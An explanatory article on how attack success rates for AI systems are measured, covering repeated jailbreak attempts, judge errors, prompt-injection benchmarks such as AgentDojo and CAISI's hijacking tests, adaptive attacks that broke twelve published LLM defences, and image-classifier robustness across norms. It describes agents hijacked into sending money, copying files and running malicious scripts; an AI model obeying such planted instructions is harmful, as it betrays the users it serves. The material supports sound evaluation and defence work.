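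Using the same procedure twice doesn't guarantee that the scores are comparable. If a benchmark's test items end up in the training data of a model's next version, the old and new versions' scores on that benchmark can mean different things. A precise definition of an undesirable response can also have nothing to do with safety. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a tester who defines it as any response containing the word "hibiscus".

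Their argument applies only to comparisons of attack success rates. A tester who finds one way to make the email assistant leak the contract files has proved that the leak is possible, and the owner can start fixing it without knowing any rate.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

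1 − (1 − p)^k.

This grows quickly, as the table shows.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | almost 100% |

The figure of 392 comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which Chouldechova and colleagues use as a case study. Huang and colleagues developed a jailbreak that leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's text-generation settings. They tried 49 settings on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, and drew eight responses at each, for 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge evaluated that one. They compared this method with an existing attack that runs a 500-step search for text to append to the request. For that attack, they judged a single response to the final version of the request.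 The new method scored 89% and the existing one 31%.

The 89% is close to the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 31% is the share for which the only response tested succeeds. The older attack used a lot of computation in its 500 steps, but only one of the versions it produced was tested. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have tested 392 of the 500 versions and counted a request as a success if any of them worked.

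They then repeated the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 with the same 100 requests, drawing 49 responses at every setting. A single response succeeded about 20% of the time at nearly every setting, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with the temperature. At high temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, but more requests had a chance slightly above zero, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

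Suppose an attack on one model always succeeds for 20 of 100 requests and never for the other 80, while on another model each attempt has a 20% chance of success for every request. Both models have an attack success rate of 20% at one attempt. At 49 attempts, the first still has a rate of 20%, while the second has a rate of practically 100%. The rate at one attempt therefore does not determine the rate at many, even if the attempts are independent, because the latter also depends on how the chance of success varies between requests.

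Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often repetition alone succeeds. They sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, at a very high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The requests came from a 2024 comparison by Chu and colleagues, in which 17 jailbreak methods had about 50 tries per request. The best method reached 88% on this model, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies' judges were not identical, so the 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable, but Chouldechova and colleagues expect that the judges would mostly agree. They recommend that any new attack scored on many tries be required to beat plain repetition with the same number of tries.

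This result is for one model from 2023, at a setting that a product's owner might not let users choose. It is good evidence that repeated attempts raise the measured success rate, but much weaker evidence about how vulnerable current models are. The result also depends on the 160 requests, many of which are poor tests.

### Test requests that break no rule

Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of major AI companies, ten in each of 16 categories. With one try and no jailbreak, between 31% and 52% of the requests succeeded, depending on the model. In some categories, between 80% and 94% did. Either these models were remarkably unsafe or the requests were not very harmful.

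Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found many harmless ones. The adult content category, for example, included a request for tips on using dating apps. They also checked all ten requests in the political activities category against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying would clearly have broken the policy for one request, which Llama 3 refused. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed.

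Much of the problem was the wording of the requests. Most of the ten asked whether the model could do something, so a model that said yes and asked for details had not yet done it. In one case, Llama 3 answered as if the question were about a marketing campaign, which the policy on politics does not cover. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate of over 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's ban, a conclusion that Chouldechova and colleagues call misleading.

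They examined only one category in such detail, and some of their seven borderline verdicts could go the other way, so we can't tell from the count how common the problem is in other benchmarks. If 30 of 100 test requests are harmless, a model that answers those 30 and refuses the 70 harmful ones has an attack success rate of 30%. A model that refuses everything is useless but has a rate of zero.

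For this reason, a success rate is more informative alongside a measure of helpfulness. In its system card (a developer's published report on its tests of a new model) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gives results for 49 malicious coding requests and 61 that were benign or had both good and bad uses, each run ten times. The model refused 77.8% of the malicious requests and helped with 93.1% of the others. With extra standing instructions, the figures rose to 97.4% and 96.5%, which could not have happened if the model had only refused more of everything.

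Unequal difficulty also spoils comparisons between categories. A model may seem more vulnerable to requests about adult content than about hate speech only because the testers wrote easier requests about adult content. Chouldechova and colleagues would accept the comparison if both sets of requests came from what users send to the system. The difference would then reflect how often each kind of undesirable response occurs in normal use.

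### Errors by the judge

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If α is the true rate at one attempt, the expected observed rate is

TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that are equally vulnerable, with a true rate of 0.5. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but it makes different mistakes:

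| | TPR | FPR | Calculation | Expected observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 | 0.46 |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 | 0.60 |

A buyer would conclude that system A is safer, although the only difference is in how the judge reads the two systems' answers. The judge's overall accuracy gives no warning. Testers who know both error rates for each system can solve the formula for α:

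α = (observed rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

For system B this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5, the same as for system A. Estimating the error rates requires labeling a sample of each system's responses by hand. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target model and each attack method, and note that jailbreak studies rarely do so.

False positives matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose the true success rate is 0.1% and the judge catches every success but has a false positive rate of 1%. The observed rate will be about 1.1%, and roughly ten in eleven of the recorded successes will be mistakes. Repeated attempts make this worse. If the judge's errors are independent, 100 attempts per goal will produce at least one false success on about 63% of goals, even if no attack works. In practice, a judge probably repeats its mistakes on similar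 responses, so the effect should be smaller. Still, when there are few recorded successes, having a person read all of them is worthwhile.

Some judges are designed to err mostly in one direction. Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the judge in a test of its browser extension, and describes it as having near-perfect recall (a TPR close to 1) but some false positives. By the formula, such a judge overstates the success rate. This is the safer error for someone deciding whether to deploy a system, but it can still distort a comparison between systems.

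Judges can misclassify some models' replies more often than others'. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which two judges often mistook a characteristic safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language-model judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order. Judging errors can also vary by attack. Attacks that append strings of nonsense may produce more muddled replies, and another study found that common judges tend to count such replies as successes.

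Erez and colleagues measured how much the judge affects the success rates reported by Garak, a widely used open-source scanner that sends a large collection of attacks to a model. They ran 25 of its attack categories against three models and collected about 23,000 prompts with their responses. They then applied two judges to the same responses, so any difference in the results came from the judges. One was Garak's own set of evaluators, most of which are rules such as keyword matching, and the other was a language model given a general description of what counts as success.

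The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of the responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of them in six categories. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% to 97% across categories. Two judges who tossed coins would disagree about half the time, so the 97% cannot be random error. The judges were presumably applying nearly opposite ideas of success in that category.

These percentages do not measure error in the success rate itself. If one judge counts ten responses that another rejects, and rejects ten that the other counts, they disagree on 20 responses but report the same rate. Erez and colleagues therefore also estimated the uncertainty in the reported scores, and found that the scores can vary by up to ±33% depending on the judge.

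They then used a third model, validated on a sample labelled by people, to check the verdicts in the unstable categories. They report that replacing the weak evaluators raised accuracy, meaning agreement with the third model, from 72% to 89%. If the language-model judge and the third model make the same mistakes, the 89% is too high. The finding that scores depend on the judge does not rely on this check, because it only requires the two judges to disagree.

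### Agents, useful work and partial progress

Judging whether an attack succeeded is easier when the attacker wants an action instead of a piece of text. The prompt injection benchmark AgentDojo simulates settings such as banking, workplace chat and travel planning. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. The user might ask the agent to pay a bill, while the attacker has planted instructions in the bill to send money to another account. The attack success rate is the share of these pairs in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal. Code checks the simulated accounts and mailboxes afterwards, so nobody has to decide whether a reply sounds harmful.

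AgentDojo's second measure is utility, the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes. Testers measure it with and without an attack. An email assistant that ignored every incoming message would have an attack success rate of zero, but its utility would be low because it couldn't complete tasks that require reading those messages.

Even with both measures, a low success rate can reflect an agent's limited ability rather than its resistance to attack. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, tested several agents on AgentDojo and warn that this may be the only reason for the low measured risk in the weaker ones. An agent that cannot work out how to make a bank transfer will not make one for an attacker either. If the developer later improves the underlying model, the success rate could rise even if the agent tries to follow planted instructions no more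 often. A tester can separate the two explanations by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user task and checking whether it can complete it.

Zhu and Yang also measure how far an unsuccessful attack got. For each attacker's goal, they define a reference path, a sequence of tool calls that would achieve it. If the path has four calls and the agent makes three before it stops, the attack counts as a failure, but the agent has completed three quarters of the path. Two agents with success rates of zero can therefore score very differently on this measure, since one may never start the attacker's task while the other stops just before the final call.

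The measure has weaknesses. An agent may reach the attacker's goal without following the reference path, so Zhu and Yang define success only by whether the agent achieved the goal. The early steps may also be harmless. If the user's own task requires reading a file, reading it doesn't show that the attack is working.

Zhu and Yang mainly use partial progress to find better attacks, much as an image attack follows a loss that falls as it nears an error. In AgentDojo's workplace chat tests, their method succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the strongest other automated method they compared. The benchmark was the same, so the difference comes from the attacker. Their attacker can also plant text only once and cannot change it after the agent starts work, whereas developers now give attackers much more freedom in their own tests.

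### The figures for Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic had the security firm Gray Swan test Claude Opus 4.5. Gray Swan used attacks from a public contest that had worked against several models, so they were much stronger than a typical malicious email. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

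Anthropic's system card confirms the benchmark and the three attempt budgets. One chart shows results for indirect prompt injection alone, and another adds direct injection and jailbreaks. Success rates were higher in the combined chart, so anyone who quotes a figure should say which chart it comes from.

VentureBeat wrongly attributes the same three figures to coding environments. Anthropic tested coding separately, using an automated attacker that adapts to the model. In that test, a single attempt succeeded 0.3% of the time when the model reasoned at length before acting and 0.7% when it did not. With 200 attempts, the figures were 10.0% and 17.5%. A firm that relied on VentureBeat's version to choose a coding agent would overestimate the single-attempt rate by a factor of at least six.

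If every goal had the same 4.7% chance per attempt, and attempts were independent, the rate would be about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The reported figures are lower, and much lower at 100 attempts. Differences in difficulty between goals would explain this, because the first few attempts would achieve the easy goals and later attempts would keep failing at the hard ones.

The figures closely fit a simple model in which 37% of the goals are immune and each attempt at any other goal has a 7.5% chance of success.

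| Attempts | Reported | Same chance for every goal | 37% of goals immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The immune share was chosen to match the figures for one and 100 attempts, so only the middle row tests the model. Three figures are too few to prove that any goal is immune. A goal that attackers achieve once in 10,000 attempts would look almost the same as an immune one after 100 tries, and Anthropic expects determined attackers with more time to do better. Attempts at the same goal may also be similar, so that when one fails the next probably will too.

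The owner of an email assistant usually cares about only a few attacker goals, such as stealing contract files. If the simple model is right, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is close to 100% for some goals and zero for others. The average of 63% describes neither group, and the owner would have to test the theft of contract files to find out which group it belongs to.

### Later system cards

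In these cards' computer-use tests, where the model operates a computer through its screen, the results can depend heavily on a handful of goals. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in this setting succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. With safeguards on, the 200-attempt rate was 57.1%. In a coding environment, none of the attacks on the same model succeeded.

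Anthropic reports that safeguards raised the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 200 attempts from 85.7% to 92.9%. All these 200-attempt percentages for computer use are multiples of 1/14, and Anthropic says a later version of the test had 14 scenarios. If the earlier version also had 14, attacks succeeded in 12 scenarios without safeguards and 13 with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

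Anthropic had retired the Gray Swan benchmark by July 2026, when it published the system card for Claude Opus 5, because its models scored so well that the results no longer distinguished one model from the next. The new benchmark, which Gray Swan and several government institutes and developers helped to build, has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. It measures only indirect prompt injection and counts harmful actions such as leaking private data, destroying data or sending money. The last column of the table is calculated from the single-attempt rate.

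| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts if every goal had the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The reported rates again rise more slowly than they would if every attempt had the same chance of success, although the gap for Opus 5 is small and depends partly on rounding. The 2.0% cannot be compared with the 63% for Opus 4.5, because the goals, the attacks and the attempt budget all changed.

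The conditions also differ slightly within the table. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. Any effect should favor the competitors. Anthropic also warns that its result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable with the rest, because contestants had developed the attacks partly against that model.

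For other tests in the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. In coding, the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. When the model reasoned before acting, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and the successes occurred in 13 scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent chance of succeeding, we would expect successes in about 27 scenarios. In computer use, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800, all in the same scenario. The success rate was therefore about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13.

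The two rates can move in opposite directions. Anthropic tested a safeguard that inspects what the model's tools return before the model acts on it. For Claude Mythos 5, another of its models, the share of attack attempts in coding that succeeded fell from 0.45% to 0.41% with the safeguard, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from eight to 11. Chance may account for both changes. A report that gave only one of the rates would have made the safeguard look slightly helpful or slightly harmful, depending on which rate it gave.

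Tests with the same name may also change between cards. In the coding test, the attack success rate at 200 attempts was 10.0% for Opus 4.5 and 32.5% (13 of 40 scenarios) for Opus 5. But the attacker used against Opus 5 had already trained on the same scenarios against earlier models, so the higher rate does not by itself show that Opus 5 is less robust. The same attacker succeeded in 23 of the 40 scenarios against Opus 4.8. The browser test changed as well. For Opus 4.5, the rate was a share of only the attacks that the model came across, and a language model judged whether they succeeded. For Opus 5, Anthropic picked environments where the model always sees the attack, and a program checked the outcome.

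With the strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in ten attempts at each of the browser test's 129 scenarios. Even a result of zero has a margin of error. If the scenarios were a random sample from a larger set, up to 2.3% of that set could be vulnerable, at the 95% confidence level.

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public experiment that also recorded no successful attacks. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 messages to a real email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, trying to make it reveal the contents of a secret file. If these had been 6,000 independent attempts with equal chances of success, the chance per attempt would be below about 0.05%, again with 95% confidence.

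The attempts were not independent, however. The assistant at first read messages in batches, and an obvious attack at the start of a batch made it suspicious of the rest, so Irarrázaval changed the setup to handle each message separately. After about 500 messages, it also wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. He had told it not to reply to emails, although it could, so an attacker had to overcome that instruction as well. An assistant that answers its owner's email would not have this protection.

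## Does a good score hold against attacks the test left out?

An attack left out of a test may follow the test's rules but search better than the attacks the testers ran, or it may break those rules. Suppose the email assistant's spam filter has a robust accuracy of 70% when an attacker may change each number in a picture by up to eight brightness steps. If a better search finds changes within that limit that reduce accuracy to 20%, the 70% was wrong. The 70% may still be right if the filter fails when an attacker draws a thick line across the picture, because the test never covered lines.

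### Image defences that failed under stronger attacks

By July 2018, Carlini, Wagner and Athalye had found that 18 published image defences were weaker than their designers had reported. Gilmer and colleagues give this count in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adding up three re-evaluations, two by Carlini and Wagner and one by those two with Athalye. In all three, the attackers still made small changes to images, measured by a norm, but searched for those changes more effectively. Some of the designers' own attacks had stalled because the defences masked the gradients.

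Many of the defences were detectors, which try to recognise an altered image instead of classifying it correctly. Gilmer and colleagues explain that detectors can look better than they are when the attacker must settle on a procedure before the defender builds anything. The procedure will keep producing altered images of the same general sort, so the defender can collect samples and train a detector on them. An attacker who chooses a procedure after the detector is built can design it to evade the detector, and the old samples are then a poor guide to the new images.

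A product on sale is usually in the second position. Its maker can recover some of the advantage by retraining it often, as spam filter companies do, but only against attacks that somebody has already seen.

### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests of language-model defences have repeated the early mistakes of image research. Many designers replay a fixed list of jailbreaks or injections that worked on earlier models. Others run a general-purpose search for attacks with little computing power and do not adapt it to the defence.

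The researchers, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the team chose the attack it thought most likely to work from four families: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, a search program, and attacks by more than 500 people in an online competition. The team used the original papers' benchmarks, added some others, and checked by hand that successful attacks had not merely fooled the automated judge.

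| Defence | How it is supposed to work | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Wording in the prompt stresses the user's own request | Above 95% success |
| RPO | Optimised wording in the prompt discourages harmful answers | 98% success |
| Circuit Breakers | The model trains on examples of jailbreaks | 100% success |
| StruQ | The model trains on examples of injections | Success in every case tested |
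| MetaSecAlign | The model trains on examples of injections | 96% success |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector flags suspicious text | Above 90% success |
| PIGuard | A separate detector flags suspicious text | 71% success |
| Data Sentinel | A hidden test checks whether the text has redirected the model | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | A second, hidden run checks whether injected text caused an action | 76% success, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

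MetaSecAlign provides the clearest comparison. Its designers reported that AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96% in the same setting with their search program. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching also looked strong against the standard attacks, which succeeded as little as 1% of the time.

The percentages cannot be used to rank the defences because, as Nasr and colleagues warn, the benchmarks differ. PIGuard's 71%, for example, does not prove that it is stronger than RPO.

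The results also don't show how much work each defence adds for an attacker. The researchers assumed an attacker with ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten at all. In the detector tests, the search program also received the detector's confidence score after each try, which a stranger emailing the office worker would not normally see. Nasr and colleagues reply that nobody should count a defence as truly secure if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours, though they accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers. A defence that fails in this study may still be worth having for a firm whose likely attackers are opportunists.

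On a selected subset of the tests, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every case. The search program therefore missed attacks that existed. These rates don't compare one person with one program, because a test counted as a human success if any one of hundreds of people succeeded.

The same gap would be surprising in image research, where programs that need little computation, such as PGD, find errors far more effectively than people can. A fixed set of programs such as AutoAttack can therefore serve as a reasonable standard for images. Nasr and colleagues say that automated attacks on language models are slower and less reliable, and that experts routinely outperform them. A low attack success rate in an automated test is therefore weaker evidence of security for a language model than a high AutoAttack score is for an image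 classifier. They also advise designers not to treat the attacks in their paper as the new test to pass.

### Adapting the attack to one agent

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured the effect of adaptation on a single model. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of agents running on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. "Agent hijacking" is CAISI's term for prompt injection that makes an agent carry out a harmful task. The model was a hard target because it was one of the best performers on AgentDojo and resisted known attacks much better than the previous version.

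CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random selection of the user tasks in AgentDojo's workplace environment, then measured success on other tasks from that environment. AgentDojo's strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The attackers had not practised on the scored tasks, so the increase is not just a result of tuning the attacks to the test.

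The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so an attacker might succeed against the email assistant without knowing much about the worker's mailbox.

The 81% shows that the 11% was a poor estimate of what a skilled attacker could achieve. The newer model may still have been better than the older one, since CAISI designed the attacks for the newer model and a fair comparison would need equally well-adapted attacks on both.

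CAISI also added goals that the original benchmark lacked, including running a program from an untrusted address, copying all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently complied. Across five goals of varying seriousness, attacks had an average success rate of 57%, or 80% when the attacker had 25 attempts. Tricking the agent into running a malicious script was likely to succeed and very damaging. Stealing the user's largest files and demanding a ransom succeeded less often, but CAISI warns against ignoring it because the harm would be so great.

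CAISI published its improvements, and Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* offers a packaged version of the benchmark for others to run. Both make the test easier to repeat, but developers can train against the published scenarios, so the extended benchmark will also need new attacks.

About a year later, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported on a public contest run by Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. One success in thousands of attempts can still mean a very low success rate. The models differed sharply in how many attacks worked, and more capable models were not always harder to attack.

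The contest also helps explain why old lists of attacks have such low success rates. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on the less robust ones, but the reverse was much less likely. A list of attacks that beat earlier, less robust models will therefore probably have a low success rate against a newer model, even if the newer model has serious weaknesses of its own. Attacks that have beaten a robust model make a better test when reused.

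### Attacks that break the test's rules

The attackers described so far used better methods but stayed within the kind of attack the defence was meant to stop. Two older experiments show what can happen when the kind of attack changes.

Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defence for MNIST, a public collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The defence was a model that Madry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Many researchers had tried and failed to break it within that limit, known as an ℓ∞ bound.

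The new test dropped the limit on the size of the attacker's changes and required only that a person could still read the digit. When the attacker changed only background pixels, the model's accuracy was 0%. In a second test, the researchers drew a straight line at a random angle across the image. This attack needed no knowledge of the model or its training data and took a median of six queries to cause an error.

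Raising ε would not fix this, because a budget large enough to allow these harmless-looking changes would also allow changes to the digit itself. A white line on a black background changes some pixels by 1, the largest change possible. An ℓ∞ budget of 1 would also let the attacker turn a 3 into an 8, and no model should still answer "3" after that. Gilmer and colleagues found the same problem with the background attack under every norm.

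This was one defence on a very simple dataset. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, ran a much larger study with ImageNet-UA, a test made of attacks that defenders are not supposed to train on. The six attacks are ℓ1 changes, elastic warping, changes to the compressed form of the image, simulated fog, simulated snow, and a patterned noise called Gabor noise. The attacker optimises each effect to cause an error, so the simulated snow, for example, is harder for the model than random snow.

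The researchers trained 48 models on 100 of ImageNet's classes. They used adversarial training, in which the software repeatedly attacks the model as it learns and trains it on the resulting images. They then tested each model at six strengths of each attack and calculated

score = 100 × (sum of the model's six accuracies)/(sum of the six best accuracies achieved by training against that attack).

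A score of 50 means the model has half the accuracy that specialised training can achieve. The ImageNet-UA score is the average over the six attacks. The table shows some of the results, with ε for ℓ∞ given in brightness steps.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ attacks | ImageNet-UA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Against ℓ∞, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
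| Against ℓ∞, ε = 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| Against ℓ∞, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Against ℓ2, best result | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| Against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together, best result | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

When ε rose from 8 to 32 in training, the score against ℓ∞ attacks improved by 5.5 points while the ImageNet-UA score fell by 10.4. A buyer who saw only the ℓ∞ score would choose the model that does worse against the other attacks. Kang and colleagues conclude that heavy ℓ∞ training makes a model fit ℓ∞ changes and do worse on everything else. Some of the fall may come from lower accuracy on clean images, which also dropped by nine points. A model that makes more mistakes on clean images will also make more under mild attacks.

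The same table shows that some protection did carry over. Moderate ℓ∞ training tripled the ImageNet-UA score, and even the worst ℓ∞ model in the table scored more than twice as high as the ordinary model. Training against ℓ2 attacks helped against every unforeseen attack except fog, including warping and snow, which look nothing like an ℓ2 change. Adding ℓ∞ attacks to the ℓ2 training doubled the computation but raised the score by only 0.2 points.

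The scores probably overstate the robustness of all the models, because the attacker had to make the model choose one particular wrong class, picked at random, which is harder than causing any error.

### Robustness to several norms in 2026

More recent models have the same weakness. Scionis and colleagues also set out to compare models across norms, including norms a model had not been trained to withstand. The table gives AutoAttack's results for some of their CIFAR-10 models at each norm's standard budget. The top row covers the three models that ranked highest under ℓ∞.

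| Attacks used in training | ℓ1, ε = 12 | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (three models) | 9.1–11.3% | 64.2–71.1% | 66.5–67.8% |
| ℓ2 (highest-ranked model) | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
| ℓ1 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |

The leading ℓ∞ models do well under ℓ2 and very badly under ℓ1. The model trained against all three norms is more balanced, but the ℓ1 model beats it under two norms and ties it under the third. The models also differ in other ways, such as architecture, so the table cannot show what caused the differences in their scores.

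Some ImageNet results are more encouraging. Three models by Singh and colleagues, trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, ranked near the top under all four norms that Scionis and colleagues used. But the ℓ∞ score alone does not identify models that also resist attacks under other norms. Two other ℓ∞-trained models had nearly equal robust accuracy under ℓ∞, at 45.2% and 46.0%, but they scored 8.6% and 36.0% under ℓ1, and 6.5% and 27.5% under ℓ2.

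To summarize robustness to several norms in one figure, researchers use union accuracy, which *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) defines as the share of images that a model classifies correctly under all three of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. A model that withstands ℓ1 attacks on 40 of 100 images and ℓ∞ attacks on 40 could have a union accuracy of zero, because the two sets of images may not overlap. *S2O* (2026) notes that union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest accuracy under any one norm. For the three leading ℓ∞ models, it is therefore at most about 9–11% at these budgets.

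Union accuracy also depends on three budgets, one for each norm, so two union accuracies are comparable only if all three budgets match. *S2O* reports union accuracy for two sets of budgets. One set uses 2/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2, the other uses 8/255 and 1.5, and both use 12 for ℓ1.

Methods designed for several norms are improving slowly. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, *Robust CurveMoE* reports a union accuracy of 18.23%, up from 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it reports 39.65%, up from 37.52%. The new method correctly classifies 73.58% of the unaltered pictures in that subset, so almost half of its correct answers become wrong under at least one of the three attacks. These are the designers' own results, and a stronger attack could lower them.

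The loss varies a lot between studies. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that ten RobustBench models lost an average of 23.5 percentage points between their ℓ∞ score and their score under their worst norm. For the three leading CIFAR-10 models above, the loss is about 57 points. The choice of models, attacks and ℓ1 budget could all contribute to the difference, so neither figure can be used to reliably convert an ℓ∞ score into a score for other attacks. In both studies, ℓ1 attacks are the main weakness of ℓ∞-trained models.

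### Why protection against one attack may not extend to another

Adversarial training reduces errors on the images that the attacker may produce during training, but it does little to constrain the model's output on other images. For example, an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, though each by only about 0.03. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 12 can change 12 numbers all the way from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone. Training against only the ℓ∞ attacker never exposes the model to changes that large.

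The ℓ∞ attacker can also make changes that exceed the ℓ1 budget. If the ℓ∞ attacker changes every number by the full amount allowed, the changes add up to about 96, eight times the ℓ1 budget. Each budget allows some changes that the other doesn't, so even perfect robustness under one would not guarantee robustness under the other.

Training on a fixed collection of attacks is weaker still, because the model can learn what those examples have in common without becoming harder to attack in general. Nasr and colleagues say that in image research, adversarial training produced meaningful robustness only when it searched for new attacks on the model throughout training, and then only against the kinds of attack the search covered. They draw the same lesson from the failure of language model defences that trained on examples of attacks. Their attackers often got past these defences by imitating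 the developer's instructions.

A detector's score can depend on how similar the test attacks are to those it was trained on. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) trained a detector on images from a single one-step gradient attack, FGSM, and tested it on seven other attacks. Its macro-F1 score, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, was 99.25% against other gradient attacks but 84.39% against TIPIM, which the paper treats as a physical attack. The detector had learned something that the gradient attacks share and TIPIM partly lacks. This kind of test also leaves out adaptive attacks, in which an attacker who knows about the detector tries to remove whatever it detects.

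Protecting a model against one attack sometimes makes it weaker against another. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) examines 21 attacks on CIFAR-10 and discusses conflicting pairs, in which training against one attack increases the errors caused by the other. In its experiments, training against ℓp attacks helped with most semantic attacks, which alter properties such as colour or rotation instead of individual pixels, but training against most semantic attacks tended to reduce ℓp robustness. However, the model was already robust under ℓ∞ when the experiments started, so it had more ℓp robustness to lose than to gain from further training.

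Robustness therefore does transfer to other attacks, but unevenly, and the transfer does not always require adversarial training. Kang and colleagues tested AugMix, a method that trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits. It raised a standard model's ImageNet-UA score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on unaltered images. ℓ2 training raised the score more but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by almost ten points.

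### What the claimed threat model protects

A designer can answer much of this by saying that an attack refutes a defence only if it falls within the threat model the designer claimed. Madry and colleagues claimed that their digit classifier withstood ℓ∞ changes up to 0.3. A line across the digit is a much larger change, so the classifier's failure does not contradict their claim. This reply is fair, because without fixed rules a critic could always propose another kind of attack and nobody could confirm a defence. Gilmer and colleagues also acknowledge that fixed rules encouraged follow-up research.

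A good ℓp score can support a paper's claim about ℓp attacks, but not a broader claim that the classifier is secure. Gilmer and colleagues note that the researchers who introduced the ℓp test meant it as a toy problem and hoped that solutions to it would also work elsewhere. In practice, the best solutions were trained specifically for that test. Anyone who sells a spam filter as "secure against altered images" on the basis of an ℓ∞ score is relying on that hope and needs separate evidence that the filter withstands other kinds of alteration.

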